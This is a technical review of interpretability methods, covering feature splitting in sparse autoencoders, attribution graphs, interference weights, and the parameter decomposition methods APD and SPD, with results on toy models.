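As a dictionary grows, one broad latent often breaks into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In one small language model, a latent for text in base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) became three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became more specific as the transcoder grew.

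The finer latents could reflect real distinctions in the model, but the training loss can also produce them when the model makes no such distinctions. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one, so its sparsity penalty is smaller even though the model has six features. Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, using artificial data with two features. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents reached a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

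A specific latent can also replace a general one on some inputs. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", because a latent for "short" already encoded its first letter. Anyone using the general latent to find words beginning with S would miss "short".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary is the correct one, with latents that are unique, complete and impossible to split further. To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 small into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had been missing information, while others duplicated latents it already had.

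To test whether latents could be split further, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The direction for "Einstein" split into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the first SAE's directions, using about four of its own directions for each. This is good evidence that the latents are not basic units of the dictionary, but weaker evidence about the model, because the test used only the SAE's directions and never intervened on the model.

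Leask and colleagues still consider SAEs useful and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. One partial remedy is the "Matryoshka" SAE, which must reconstruct the activations from small subsets of its latents as well as from the full set. This discourages specific latents from replacing general ones, and in a test on first letters it cut the rate of such replacements from 0.49 to 0.05. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem. These failures aren't evidence against superposition itself, since Shi and colleagues show that a sparsity penalty can make a general latent fail to activate even when there are only two features and their directions are perpendicular.

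### Arrangements of features

A dictionary of directions does not show how they are arranged. Several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, researchers took the part of a layer's activation that lies in the plane of the circle and replaced it with its value from another prompt. This had most of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activation. A separate latent for each day would not explain why the model can count forward from Saturday to Monday.

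The features behind the circle might still be single directions, because a network that compresses twelve correlated features, such as the months, into a small space can produce a similar circle. Sharkey and colleagues think dictionaries may be enough if only the relations between neighbouring features matter. If a model depends on the arrangement of all its features at once, the problem is much more serious.

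### A substitute that works differently

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output without computing it in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the transcoder's simpler functions are hard to relate to the weights and nonlinearities that compute that output in the original network. It is then unclear which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or whether the transcoder's explanation will hold on a different kind of text.

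Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give an example. When a model with per-layer transcoders is asked to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", it shows a chain of seven Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the whole chain with latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen latents activate Denmark latents and the two groups then strengthen each other. If the original model also works this way, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

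They also changed activations in both the original model and its corrected substitute, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The effects differed more in later layers, especially in size, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

The graphs predict a good deal about the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model, and interventions usually confirmed the mechanisms in the case studies. But those interventions typically changed several latents together, at whichever layer had the largest effect, which is a weaker test than predicting what each latent does at each layer.

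### Attention

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, an attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which an induction head matches the two uses of "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about a date, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" but doesn't show how the model recognised the correct date.

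An attention score depends on a pair of tokens, so explaining it means considering pairs of latents, and the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of latents. Several attention heads may also jointly perform one function. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses these difficulties by adding explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Bushnaq and colleagues see an advantage for weight decomposition here, since it treats attention and MLP matrices in the same way.

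### Interference weights

Even with a perfect dictionary, the latents that separate overlapping features still interact through the same residual stream. Their directions overlap there, so the virtual weights between them contain accidental connections as well as real ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the accidental connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

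The pentagon shows how they arise. Suppose a later latent should respond to feature 1 with strength 1 and to feature 2 with strength 0.5, and should ignore the rest. A simple way to build it is to add the two directions in those proportions, so that it reads u = w₁ + 0.5 w₂. Its virtual weight from feature i is then u · wᵢ:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
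| Intended connection | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accidental part | 0.15 | 0.31 | −0.65 | −1.21 | −0.10 |
| Virtual weight | 1.15 | 0.81 | −0.65 | −1.21 | −0.10 |

The largest virtual weight, −1.21 from feature 4, is entirely accidental. The weights from features 1 and 2 are partly real and partly accidental. Choosing a different u can't fix this, because u has only two components and there are five weights to set.

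Whether the accidental weight matters depends on how often feature 4 occurs together with feature 1 or 2 in the data, which the weights don't show. If they never occur together, the weight only pushes down a latent that was already off. If features 1 and 4 occur together, the latent receives 1.15 − 1.21 = −0.06 and stays off when it should be on.

Olah and colleagues trained toy networks from different random starting points. In a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the real weights were similar across runs, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. They present this as a preliminary note and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

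One could remove each virtual weight and see whether the loss rises, but with 10 million latents there are about 100 trillion pairs to test. A method that needs less computation gives more weight to connections between latents that are often active together. This makes the connections of many latents easier to interpret, but it misses cases in which one latent regularly keeps another inactive. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs largely to avoid these problems. Each graph includes only the latents active on one prompt, which avoids most of the difficulty but means that the graph applies only to that prompt.

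*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports the same effect in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. This example doesn't depend on the quality of any dictionary, because the weight connects an input token directly to an output token.

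The model has about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so filtering alone would leave tens of millions to interpret. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model needs a better set of units.

Interference weights are the most direct reason for decomposing the weights. One can look for the parts of a matrix that the network needs on each input, rather than interpret the weights through an estimated list of features. Olah and colleagues doubt one assumption of this approach, that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. Suppose two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and the network must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so it isn't the sum of two separate doublings. Decomposing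 the matrices also leaves as much superposition in the residual stream as before. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference when one piece of the weights writes to the stream and another reads from it.

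## Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, January 2025

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues, then at Apollo Research, published attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights according to how the network uses them. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and APD runs the network on training inputs to determine how to divide them. It therefore differs from singular value decomposition, which uses only the weights, and from sparse autoencoders, which use only activations.

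### Looking for mechanisms in parameter space

The N weights of a network, listed in order, form a vector θ*, which is a point in parameter space. A parameter component P_c is another vector of the same length. It gives a value for every weight, so it also defines a network with the same architecture. Braun and colleagues looked for mechanisms in parameter space because training changes the weight vector, so everything the network has learned must be encoded in that vector.

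Components in parameter space can also capture mechanisms that are hard to describe with individual neurons, heads or single directions. A component can include parts of many neurons, several heads or several layers. It can act on a plane, for example by rotating the circle on which a model represents the days of the week. There can be more components than neurons.

Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space implements the fact about the colour of the sky in the earlier example, however many layers are involved. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on text that calls for the fact, but subtracting the vector from the weights doesn't change the output on other text. Researchers could therefore find mechanisms by looking for vectors that can be subtracted without changing the output on text that doesn't need them. They wouldn't have to decide in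 advance what the mechanisms do.

Many sets of vectors add up to θ*, so Braun and colleagues set three criteria for a good one:

- Parameter faithfulness: the components sum to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component does as little computation as possible.

Each of these requirements rules out a useless decomposition. Without simplicity, a single component equal to θ* would satisfy the other two requirements. Without minimality, every individual weight could be its own component, and almost every input would need almost all of them. Without faithfulness, the components could produce the right outputs through different computations from the network's own, which is the main criticism of transcoders.

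### The shortest description

The criteria come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Here, the data are which parts the network used on each input and how much each mattered.

If the weights split into C rank-one pieces and it takes α bits to record how much one piece mattered, recording this for every piece takes Cα bits per input. When only a few pieces matter, it takes fewer bits to list just those, with log₂C bits to name each piece and α bits for its value. With 1,024 pieces and 16 bits of precision, the full record takes 16,384 bits, while a list of five active pieces takes 5 × (10 + 16) = 130 bits.

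If two pieces are always active together, naming them once instead of twice saves another 10 bits. Merging them into a single rank-two component is therefore worthwhile. Components can then have any rank, and the cost of describing input x is

L_MDL(x) = Σ_c ‖A_c(x)‖₀ ( log₂C + α Σ_l rank(P_c,l) )

where ‖A_c(x)‖₀ is 1 if component c affects the output and 0 if it doesn't, and P_c,l is the component's matrix in layer l. The log₂C term penalises the number of active components, which gives minimality. The rank term penalises their complexity, which gives simplicity.

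α determines how finely the network is divided. Merging two rank-one pieces is worthwhile if log₂C times the frequency with which both are active exceeds α times the frequency with which exactly one is active. In the example, both pieces must be active together at least 1.6 times as often as exactly one is active. If α is zero, all the pieces merge into the original network, and if α is very large, every component has rank one.

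The description-length argument supports minimality better than it supports rank as a measure of simplicity. A reader of the forum post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* asked why a rank-two component should need 2α bits, since APD works with one importance value per component. A member of the team replied that the idea was to record a value for each rank-one part, but agreed that it was unclear why anyone would want those separate values. A preference for low rank is still reasonable, but it is an extra assumption.

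### How the algorithm works

Counting active components and calculating ranks both involve sudden jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise L_MDL directly. APD uses smoother substitutes. It starts with C random components and repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and calculate the gradient of every output with respect to every weight.
2. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component matters on each input. This estimate is the component's attribution.
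3. Keep the components with the largest attributions, add them up, and run the network again with only those weights.
4. Adjust the components to lower three losses, one for each criterion.

Write f_o(x) for output o, d for the number of outputs, and let i run over all the weights. The attribution of component c is

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i (∂f_o(x)/∂θ_i) P_c,i )² )

The inner sum is the slope of output o in the direction of the component. If the output changed linearly in that direction, removing the component would change it by exactly that amount. Testing every combination of components directly would take too many runs of the network.

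Let s_c(x) be 1 for the components that APD keeps and 0 for the rest. The weights for the second run are κ(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) P_c, and the losses are

L_faithfulness = Σ_i ( θ*_i − Σ_c P_c,i )²

L_minimality(x) = D( f(x, θ*), f(x, κ(x)) )

L_simplicity(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_c,l,m|^p

L(x) = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality(x) + α L_simplicity(x)

Here D is a distance measure such as mean squared error, λ_c,l,m is the m-th singular value of component c in layer l, and researchers choose α and β by hand.

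Researchers fix the number of components to keep, k, and the minimality loss trains the top k components to reproduce the output by themselves. In practice k is an average over a batch, so an input with several active features can use more components than average. For the pentagon, APD kept 432 components across each batch of 2,048 inputs, or 0.211 per input, slightly below the average of 0.25 active features per input.

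The simplicity loss uses a power of the Schatten norm as a proxy for a matrix's rank. It raises each of the matrix's singular values λ to the power p and adds the results. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same sum of squared entries as one with singular values √2 and 0, but with p = 1 the penalty is 2 for the rank-two matrix and 1.41 for the rank-one matrix. A smaller p widens the gap, and Braun and colleagues used values of 0.9 and 1. To avoid calculating singular values at every step, APD stores each matrix as a sum of outer products u_m v_mᵀ and uses the product of the two vectors' lengths in place of λ.

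A weakness of this substitute for rank is that shrinking a component also lowers it. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* shows the effect on a network that copies its input. When matching the output had little weight in the total loss, APD spread the copying over all the components, each of which was small but still had high rank. Measuring simplicity relative to each component's size fixed this, and the active components then had visibly low rank. When matching the output had more weight, the original loss worked well. APD used the same few components on every input, so they acted as a single component.

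### Splitting the pentagon

For the pentagon, APD should find the five rank-one matrices that each hold one column of W:

W = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢᵀ

where eᵢ has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. With columns of length one, the pieces are as follows:

| Component | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.95, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, −0.81, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.59, 0, 0 |
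| 4 | 0, 0, 0, −0.81, 0 | 0, 0, 0, −0.59, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.95 |

The five matrices meet the criteria of faithfulness and simplicity, since they add up to W and each has rank one. Minimality is less obvious, because the model uses W twice, once to squeeze the features into the plane and once, transposed, to read them out again. When only feature 1 is on, components 2 to 5 contribute nothing to the squeezing. They do contribute to the readout, because their directions overlap with feature 1's. *Making sense of parameter-space decomposition* explains that ReLU makes it possible to remove them anyway. The numbers for feature 1 at full strength, with a bias of −0.31, are:

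| Stage | All five components | Component 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezed vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Readout | (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| After the bias | (0.69, 0, −1.12, −1.12, 0) | (0.69, −0.31, −0.31, −0.31, −0.31) |
| After ReLU | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

The outputs are identical, and they stay identical if one removes only part of components 2 to 5. The attributions also rank the components correctly here, but they are inaccurate about the size of the effect. The slope of output 1 along component 1 is 2, because the component acts in both uses of W, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.69.

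The split works less well when features 1 and 3 are both on. The full model then mistakenly outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is off, while components 1 and 3 alone output zero for every feature. Reproducing the mistake also requires component 2. This interference makes the small model hard to decompose, because the method has to match what the network does, including its errors.

Each component reads one input feature and writes one direction in the plane, so the five components give five directions in a two-dimensional space. A sparse autoencoder would search the activations for this kind of overcomplete set. In parameter space, which has ten dimensions because W has ten entries, the five components are linearly independent and therefore not overcomplete. APD thus recovers the overlapping directions without requiring more components than there are weights.

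Braun and colleagues ran APD on this model and on a larger one with 40 features in ten dimensions. For each feature, they found the component whose column best matched that feature's column of W, then measured the cosine similarity between the two columns and the ratio of their lengths.

| Toy model | Mean cosine similarity | Mean length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
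| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The directions are almost exactly right, but the columns are 7% to 11% too short. The components still add up to W, so the missing length must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect interference, since the model's outputs are noisy and the components may reproduce them better if each includes a little of the others' columns.

To get this result, the team also used different loss weights for the two models. For the pentagon, they had to calculate attributions from the sum of the components instead of the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. The experiment shows that APD can find the right answer, but not that it would do so if the researchers didn't already know it.

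### More functions than neurons

For a harder test, Braun and colleagues designed a model that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each of its 100 inputs is nonzero 1% of the time, with a random value between −1 and 1. The model must output

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for every input. Fixed random vectors place the inputs in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and the same vectors read the outputs back. The stream therefore supplies a noisy copy of xᵢ by itself, and the neurons have to supply the 100 ReLUs.

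The trained model spread each function over several shared neurons. This worked better than computing 50 of the functions exactly, with one neuron each, and ignoring the rest, but it was still imperfect. For one input of 1, the model gave about 1.6 instead of 2. The team called this approach "compressed computation" because they weren't sure it was the same as computation in superposition.

They ran APD on the two MLP matrices with 130 components, more than the 100 functions, because some components stop responding to any input during training. They also trained the components to match the neurons' activations, so that the components would not produce the right outputs through a different computation. APD found a component for each function. To compare a component with the original model, they multiplied how strongly an input affects each neuron by how strongly that neuron affects the matching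 output. For each function, the component used largely the same neurons as the original model.

The team then tested whether the components were separate by removing 50 of them at random. The output changed only slightly if they kept the components responsible for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if those components were among the 50 removed.

In both versions, however, the errors formed two peaks because some components also held part of a second function. Removing such a component increased the error whenever its second feature was on, even though the component mainly responsible for that feature was still in place. In the other version, components of this kind sometimes remained and partly made up for what had been removed.

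The choice of k explains some of the mixing. On average, one input is active at a time. Braun and colleagues used k = 1.28 so that there would almost never be more active features than active components. The spare components let APD split some functions across several components. With k = 1 there was less splitting, but more components held two complete functions.

### Mechanisms that span two layers

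A third model has the same task and also has 50 neurons, but with 25 in each of two layers. APD started with 200 components and again found ones that matched individual functions. These components used neurons in both layers, which decomposing one layer at a time could not show directly.

More components represented two functions than in the one-layer model, and some functions still needed several components. Both problems nearly disappeared when the team forced every component to have rank one in each matrix. A rank-one component cannot represent two of these functions. This worked because the model's true mechanisms also happen to be rank one.

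Braun and colleagues also wrote a two-layer network by hand. It computes four wavy functions, each with its own ten neurons and its own input that switches it on. Sorting the neurons into four groups would decompose the network completely, but even in the best of many runs, APD put some weights in the wrong component. Small changes in the settings also led to very different results. The team wondered whether writing the weights by hand instead of training them caused these problems.

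### Are there mechanisms to find?

Lee Sharkey, one of APD's designers, discussed these premises with Daniel Filan in episode 41 of Filan's podcast, AXRP. Filan asked whether APD discovers parts that really exist or just picks a convenient description. Sharkey had not made up his mind. He said that even for a network designed by hand, another person could give an equivalent account with more parts or more complicated ones. The designer's account would be better because it was shorter, but it might not be true in any further sense.

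If so, the toy experiments don't test whether APD's criteria are the right ones. Braun and colleagues chose the columns of W as the pentagon's true mechanisms because they are faithful, minimal and simple, which are APD's own criteria. The cosine similarity of 0.998 therefore shows only that APD can find the decomposition that best meets those criteria.

Filan also asked what would happen if one applied APD to a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer both operate whenever the car is moving, so the shortest description might treat them as a single part. Sharkey answered that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the output is getting from one place to another, the speedometer can be removed. The brakes separate from the engine because the driver doesn't always use them.

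A decomposition therefore describes a network together with a set of inputs. If two mechanisms are always active together in the data, nothing in APD's training favors separating them. Sharkey thinks this is unavoidable and would use as much varied data as possible. He hopes a good method would give the same components on a large enough subset of the data.

APD may not be able to divide some networks at all. Sharkey thought that a small network trained on modular addition (adding and keeping only the remainder) might use all its mechanisms on every input. APD would then return the whole network as one component, a result he accepts. But such a network could still perform several steps that a person would want to study separately, and APD would not separate them because they are all used on the same inputs.

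Filan objected that the experiments test representation more than computation, because each mechanism in them corresponds to one input feature. Sharkey shared the concern. An induction head would be a better test, because its parts perform successive steps and researchers already understand them, but the APD experiments didn't include attention.

### Do mechanisms add up to the weights?

APD also assumes that mechanisms combine by addition. In the forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which introduced APD's successor, a critic argued that this contradicts superposition, because if several computations share the same weights, their separate weights should add up to more than the total.

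For example, suppose three features lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a matrix multiplies everything in the plane by 5. If each feature gets its own rank-one piece, 5vᵢvᵢᵀ, the three pieces add up to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5, because each piece also responds to the other two features. Shrinking the pieces by a third corrects the sum, but each piece then multiplies its own feature by only 3.3, so removing the other two changes the output.

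Under APD, this matrix is one component of rank two, because the network does the same thing to all three features and so has only one mechanism. The same reasoning applies to the objection by Olah, Turner and Conerly that a single weight of 2 can double two features. The critic still wanted one component per feature. One of the successor method's designers thought that splitting the component would be wrong unless the network treats the features differently, and expected the second matrix of an MLP to often act as a single transformation of this kind.

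This gives APD an advantage over dictionaries of activations. A transcoder trained on a linear map can keep adding narrower latents to make its description sparser. APD can't do this without breaking the requirement that the components sum to the weights, so the team expects no equivalent of feature splitting. Under APD, a feature could also be defined as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then count as a feature only if the network had a mechanism specifically for that combination.

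The harder problem is that each neuron applies a nonlinearity, ReLU, to its total input, so removing one component can shift the point at which the neuron responds to another. Adding components can work only if the inactive ones contribute little, or if later layers remove their effects. In theoretical designs for computing in superposition, the circuits add up to the weights, and removing inactive circuits changes the output by about as much as the existing noise. The designer who answered the critic had not found a general scheme in which the circuits don't add up to the weights.

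These are theoretical designs, and Braun and colleagues say that whether trained networks work the same way is an empirical question. The toy models give limited evidence. In the pentagon and the hand-written network, each weight belongs to one mechanism, so adding the mechanisms together is trivial. Only the compressed-computation models have mechanisms that share neurons, and the ablation test mostly succeeded on those models.

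### Can one remove the unused parts?

Braun and colleagues show that a network can give the right output with only its active components kept, even when the components reveal nothing about how the original network works. Suppose each component is a specialist network that does one of the original network's tasks by a completely different method, except for a last component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the specialists. The components then sum to the original weights, and a single specialist is enough for each task.

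Braun and colleagues therefore define "inactive" more strictly, requiring that the output stay the same when the inactive components are removed partly or fully, in any combination. The specialists fail this test because the last component contains a negative copy of each of them, so removing only some of these components leaves a meaningless mixture of weights.

During training, APD uses attributions as a rough guide and runs the network with only the top components, rather than enforcing the strict definition. The random ablations of the compressed-computation model tested the components against that definition after training, and the two peaks in the errors show that the components didn't fully meet it.

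It is also unclear how much of a real network goes unused on a given input. A reader of the 2026 announcement of a later method by Bushnaq and colleagues doubted that transformers are very sparse, but thought small ones might still have satisfying sparse explanations. If most mechanisms matter a little on most inputs, a short list of active components will always leave something out.

### Why APD stayed with toy models

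Every component has as many parameters as the network, so 10,000 components for the language model with 67 million parameters would take 670 billion numbers. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, memory use grows with the square of the network's size. Braun and colleagues treat this quadratic growth as a worst case, since components of low rank would take much less memory. Each training step also needs two runs of the network and a separate backward pass for every output, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs.

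Choosing the settings is a more basic obstacle. Sharkey told Filan that the team chose k by searching for values that gave the known mechanisms, which nobody could do for a language model whose mechanisms aren't known. Minimum description length doesn't determine the settings either, because researchers must still decide how much error to allow and how simple the components should be. Apollo Research described the optimisation as "painfully brittle", although Braun and colleagues had fewer problems with their larger toy models.

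Attributions are likely to fail in attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with scores of 7 and 0. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.999, where its slope is almost flat. A gradient estimate therefore predicts that removing the component behind the score of 7 would lower the weight by only 0.006. Removing it would actually make both scores zero and lower the weight by 0.5, so APD would ignore a component that the network relies on heavily. However, one forum commenter had found that gradients and real ablations nearly always agree in practice. The team also saw little difference between them on the hand-written network, but that network has no attention.

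The simplicity loss also depends on the architecture. It sums ranks over all the matrices, so it penalizes a mechanism spread over two layers more than the same mechanism in one layer. This works against one of the reasons for using parameter space.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called APD impractical because it needs a lot of compute and is sensitive to hyperparameters. Their method replaces APD's full-size components with rank-one matrices, and its gradient attributions with learned estimates of which components can be removed.

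## Stochastic Parameter Decomposition and other 2025 methods

In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues published stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It has the same goals as APD but splits the weights into a different kind of component and uses a different method to identify which components matter on each input.

### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD splits each weight matrix W separately into C rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

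W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, which saves a lot of memory. For the language model with 67 million parameters, storing ten thousand subcomponents would take at most 38 million numbers, compared with 670 billion for ten thousand APD components.

Researchers choose the number of subcomponents, C, in advance, and it can be larger than the rank of the matrix. It must be larger for the pentagon, whose W has rank two but five mechanisms. Subcomponents that the decomposition doesn't need shrink to almost nothing during training.

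SPD has no simplicity loss, because a rank-one piece of one matrix is already as simple as APD's measure allows. However, SPD splits a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several matrices into several subcomponents, which someone then has to group. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by hand on toy models whose mechanisms they knew, but doing it for a language model would require an algorithm.

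### Causal importance and random masks

SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict that subcomponent's causal importance, g, on each input. A value of 0 means any amount of the subcomponent can be removed without changing the output, and a value of 1 means none of it can. The number of important subcomponents can vary between inputs, so researchers no longer have to guess how many should be active.

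In the toy experiments, each of these small networks received a single number, the dot product of v with the matrix's input. Bushnaq and colleagues expected larger models to need predictors that receive more information, such as the values for all the other subcomponents.

SPD tests the predictions by running the original network with randomly weakened subcomponents. For each one it draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and calculates a mask:

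m = g + (1 − g) r

The method then multiplies the subcomponent by m. For example, if g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, then m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which removes 40% of the subcomponent. With other values of r, the mask could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on, and one with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1.

This is a stricter test than simply removing everything unimportant. Suppose a network consists of a single weight of 1, and a bad decomposition splits it into three pieces, 1, 3 and −3, with importances of 1, 0 and 0. The pieces sum to the original weight. Removing the last two leaves the output unchanged, so simple removal wouldn't reveal that they are meaningless. Random masks of 0.2 and 0.7 would give

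1 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.5

which has the wrong sign. For an input of 1, the average squared error over all such masks is 1.5. The specialist networks in the previous section fail for the same reason.

Random masks also help training. APD adjusts only the components it selects, so a component that it wrongly leaves out gets no signal to correct the mistake. In SPD, even a subcomponent with g = 0 is usually partly on, so training can still adjust it based on its effect on the output.

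With hundreds of unimportant subcomponents, however, a random draw will rarely hit the combination that does the most damage. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues later used on the four-layer language model, addresses this by searching for damaging masks.

### The four losses

Write f(x, W) for the original network's output, W′ for the masked weights, N for the number of weights, L for the number of matrices and D for a measure of the difference between two outputs. The losses are

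L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_i,j ( W_l,ij − Σ_c u_l,c,i v_l,c,j )²

L_stochastic = D( f(x, W′), f(x, W) )

L_layerwise = (1/L) Σ_l D( f(x, W with only matrix l masked), f(x, W) )

L_importance = Σ_l Σ_c | g_l,c(x) |^p

and training minimises

L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

The first loss makes the subcomponents sum to the original weights. The second keeps the output nearly unchanged when subcomponents are randomly ablated. The third does the same with ablations in one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. These three alone would allow a useless solution in which every g is 1, because every mask would then be 1 and nothing would be ablated. The last loss prevents this by pushing every g towards zero until lowering it further would damage the output.

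The importance loss works even when p is greater than 1, unlike similar penalties in sparse autoencoders. With p = 2, an autoencoder could split a latent of value 1 into two latents of value 0.5 and halve its penalty. If SPD splits an important subcomponent in two, the network still needs both halves, so each has an importance close to 1 and the penalty doubles.

### Results on the toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues first ran SPD on the two models of superposition that the APD team had used. On the pentagon they started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the columns of W, and the other 15 had negligible size. For every version of these models, the mean cosine similarity between the subcomponents and the true columns was 1.000 to three decimal places. The lengths were also much closer to the truth than APD's:

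| Toy model | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, added identity matrix | correct pieces not found | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, added identity matrix | correct pieces not found | 1.031 |

APD's columns were too short because its simplicity loss falls when a component shrinks. SPD penalises the importances instead of the size of the matrices. The importances can shrink too, but this does little harm because an importance of 0.95 instead of 1 only allows the mask to vary between 0.95 and 1.

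The last two models test the APD team's prediction that weight decomposition has no equivalent of feature splitting. They have an extra matrix between the squeezing and the readout that copies its input unchanged:

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ I W x + b)

If the prediction is right, SPD should find only two subcomponents for I in the small model, because I has rank two and treats every feature the same way. It found two, plus the five for W. The two subcomponents for I matter on nearly every input, so they belong together as one mechanism, and the particular pair of directions SPD found has no meaning.

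The other models perform the APD team's compressed-computation task. In the one-layer version, SPD split the first MLP matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per input. Each used almost the same neurons and weights as the original model did for that input. The run started with only 100 subcomponents, so the number alone proves little. Researchers later disputed how many separate pieces SPD can find in such a model.

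APD had divided the second MLP matrix by function, whereas SPD found a single mechanism of rank 50, made up of 50 subcomponents that were all active together. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, but concluded that APD's was wrong because of a poorly chosen number of active components.

SPD's decomposition also depends on β₃, the weight on the importance loss. With β₃ too high, SPD likewise split the second matrix into roughly one piece per function, but the importances fell far below 1 and the masked network reproduced the output badly. With β₃ too low, a single input activated many subcomponents in the first matrix. Researchers can check for both problems without knowing the true mechanisms, which they couldn't do for APD's most sensitive setting. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model to see whether SPD returns it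 as one mechanism.

When the 50 neurons were spread over two layers, SPD started from 400 subcomponents per matrix and again found one mechanism per function, with parts in both layers. The subcomponents' effects were slightly too large, for reasons the team didn't understand. APD had failed on models with more than two layers, but SPD also decomposed a three-layer model with 51 neurons and 102 functions. It found 102 mechanisms in the input matrices and one mechanism of rank 51 in the output matrices, each spanning all three layers. Results for both the two-layer and three-layer models varied with the random starting point.

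These are clear improvements, but the evidence still comes from small networks without attention. SPD also favours mechanisms that lie in one matrix, since each further matrix adds to the importance loss. Causal importance could also miss a subcomponent that the network uses to compute an answer, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part and produce the same answer without it.

### Directions from gradients

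Two months before SPD, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced L3D in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. L3D searches for directions in parameter space along which small changes to the weights affect the network's outputs on some inputs but not on others. Unlike SPD, it doesn't split the weights themselves.

For an input x, L3D picks another input at random and uses the network's output on it, y_ref, as a reference. It then calculates how the difference between the two outputs would change with each weight:

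q = ∇_W D( f(x, W), y_ref )

The result is a vector with one entry per weight. L3D learns two matrices, V_in and V_out, that rebuild q from a few directions:

q̂ = V_out TopK( V_in q )

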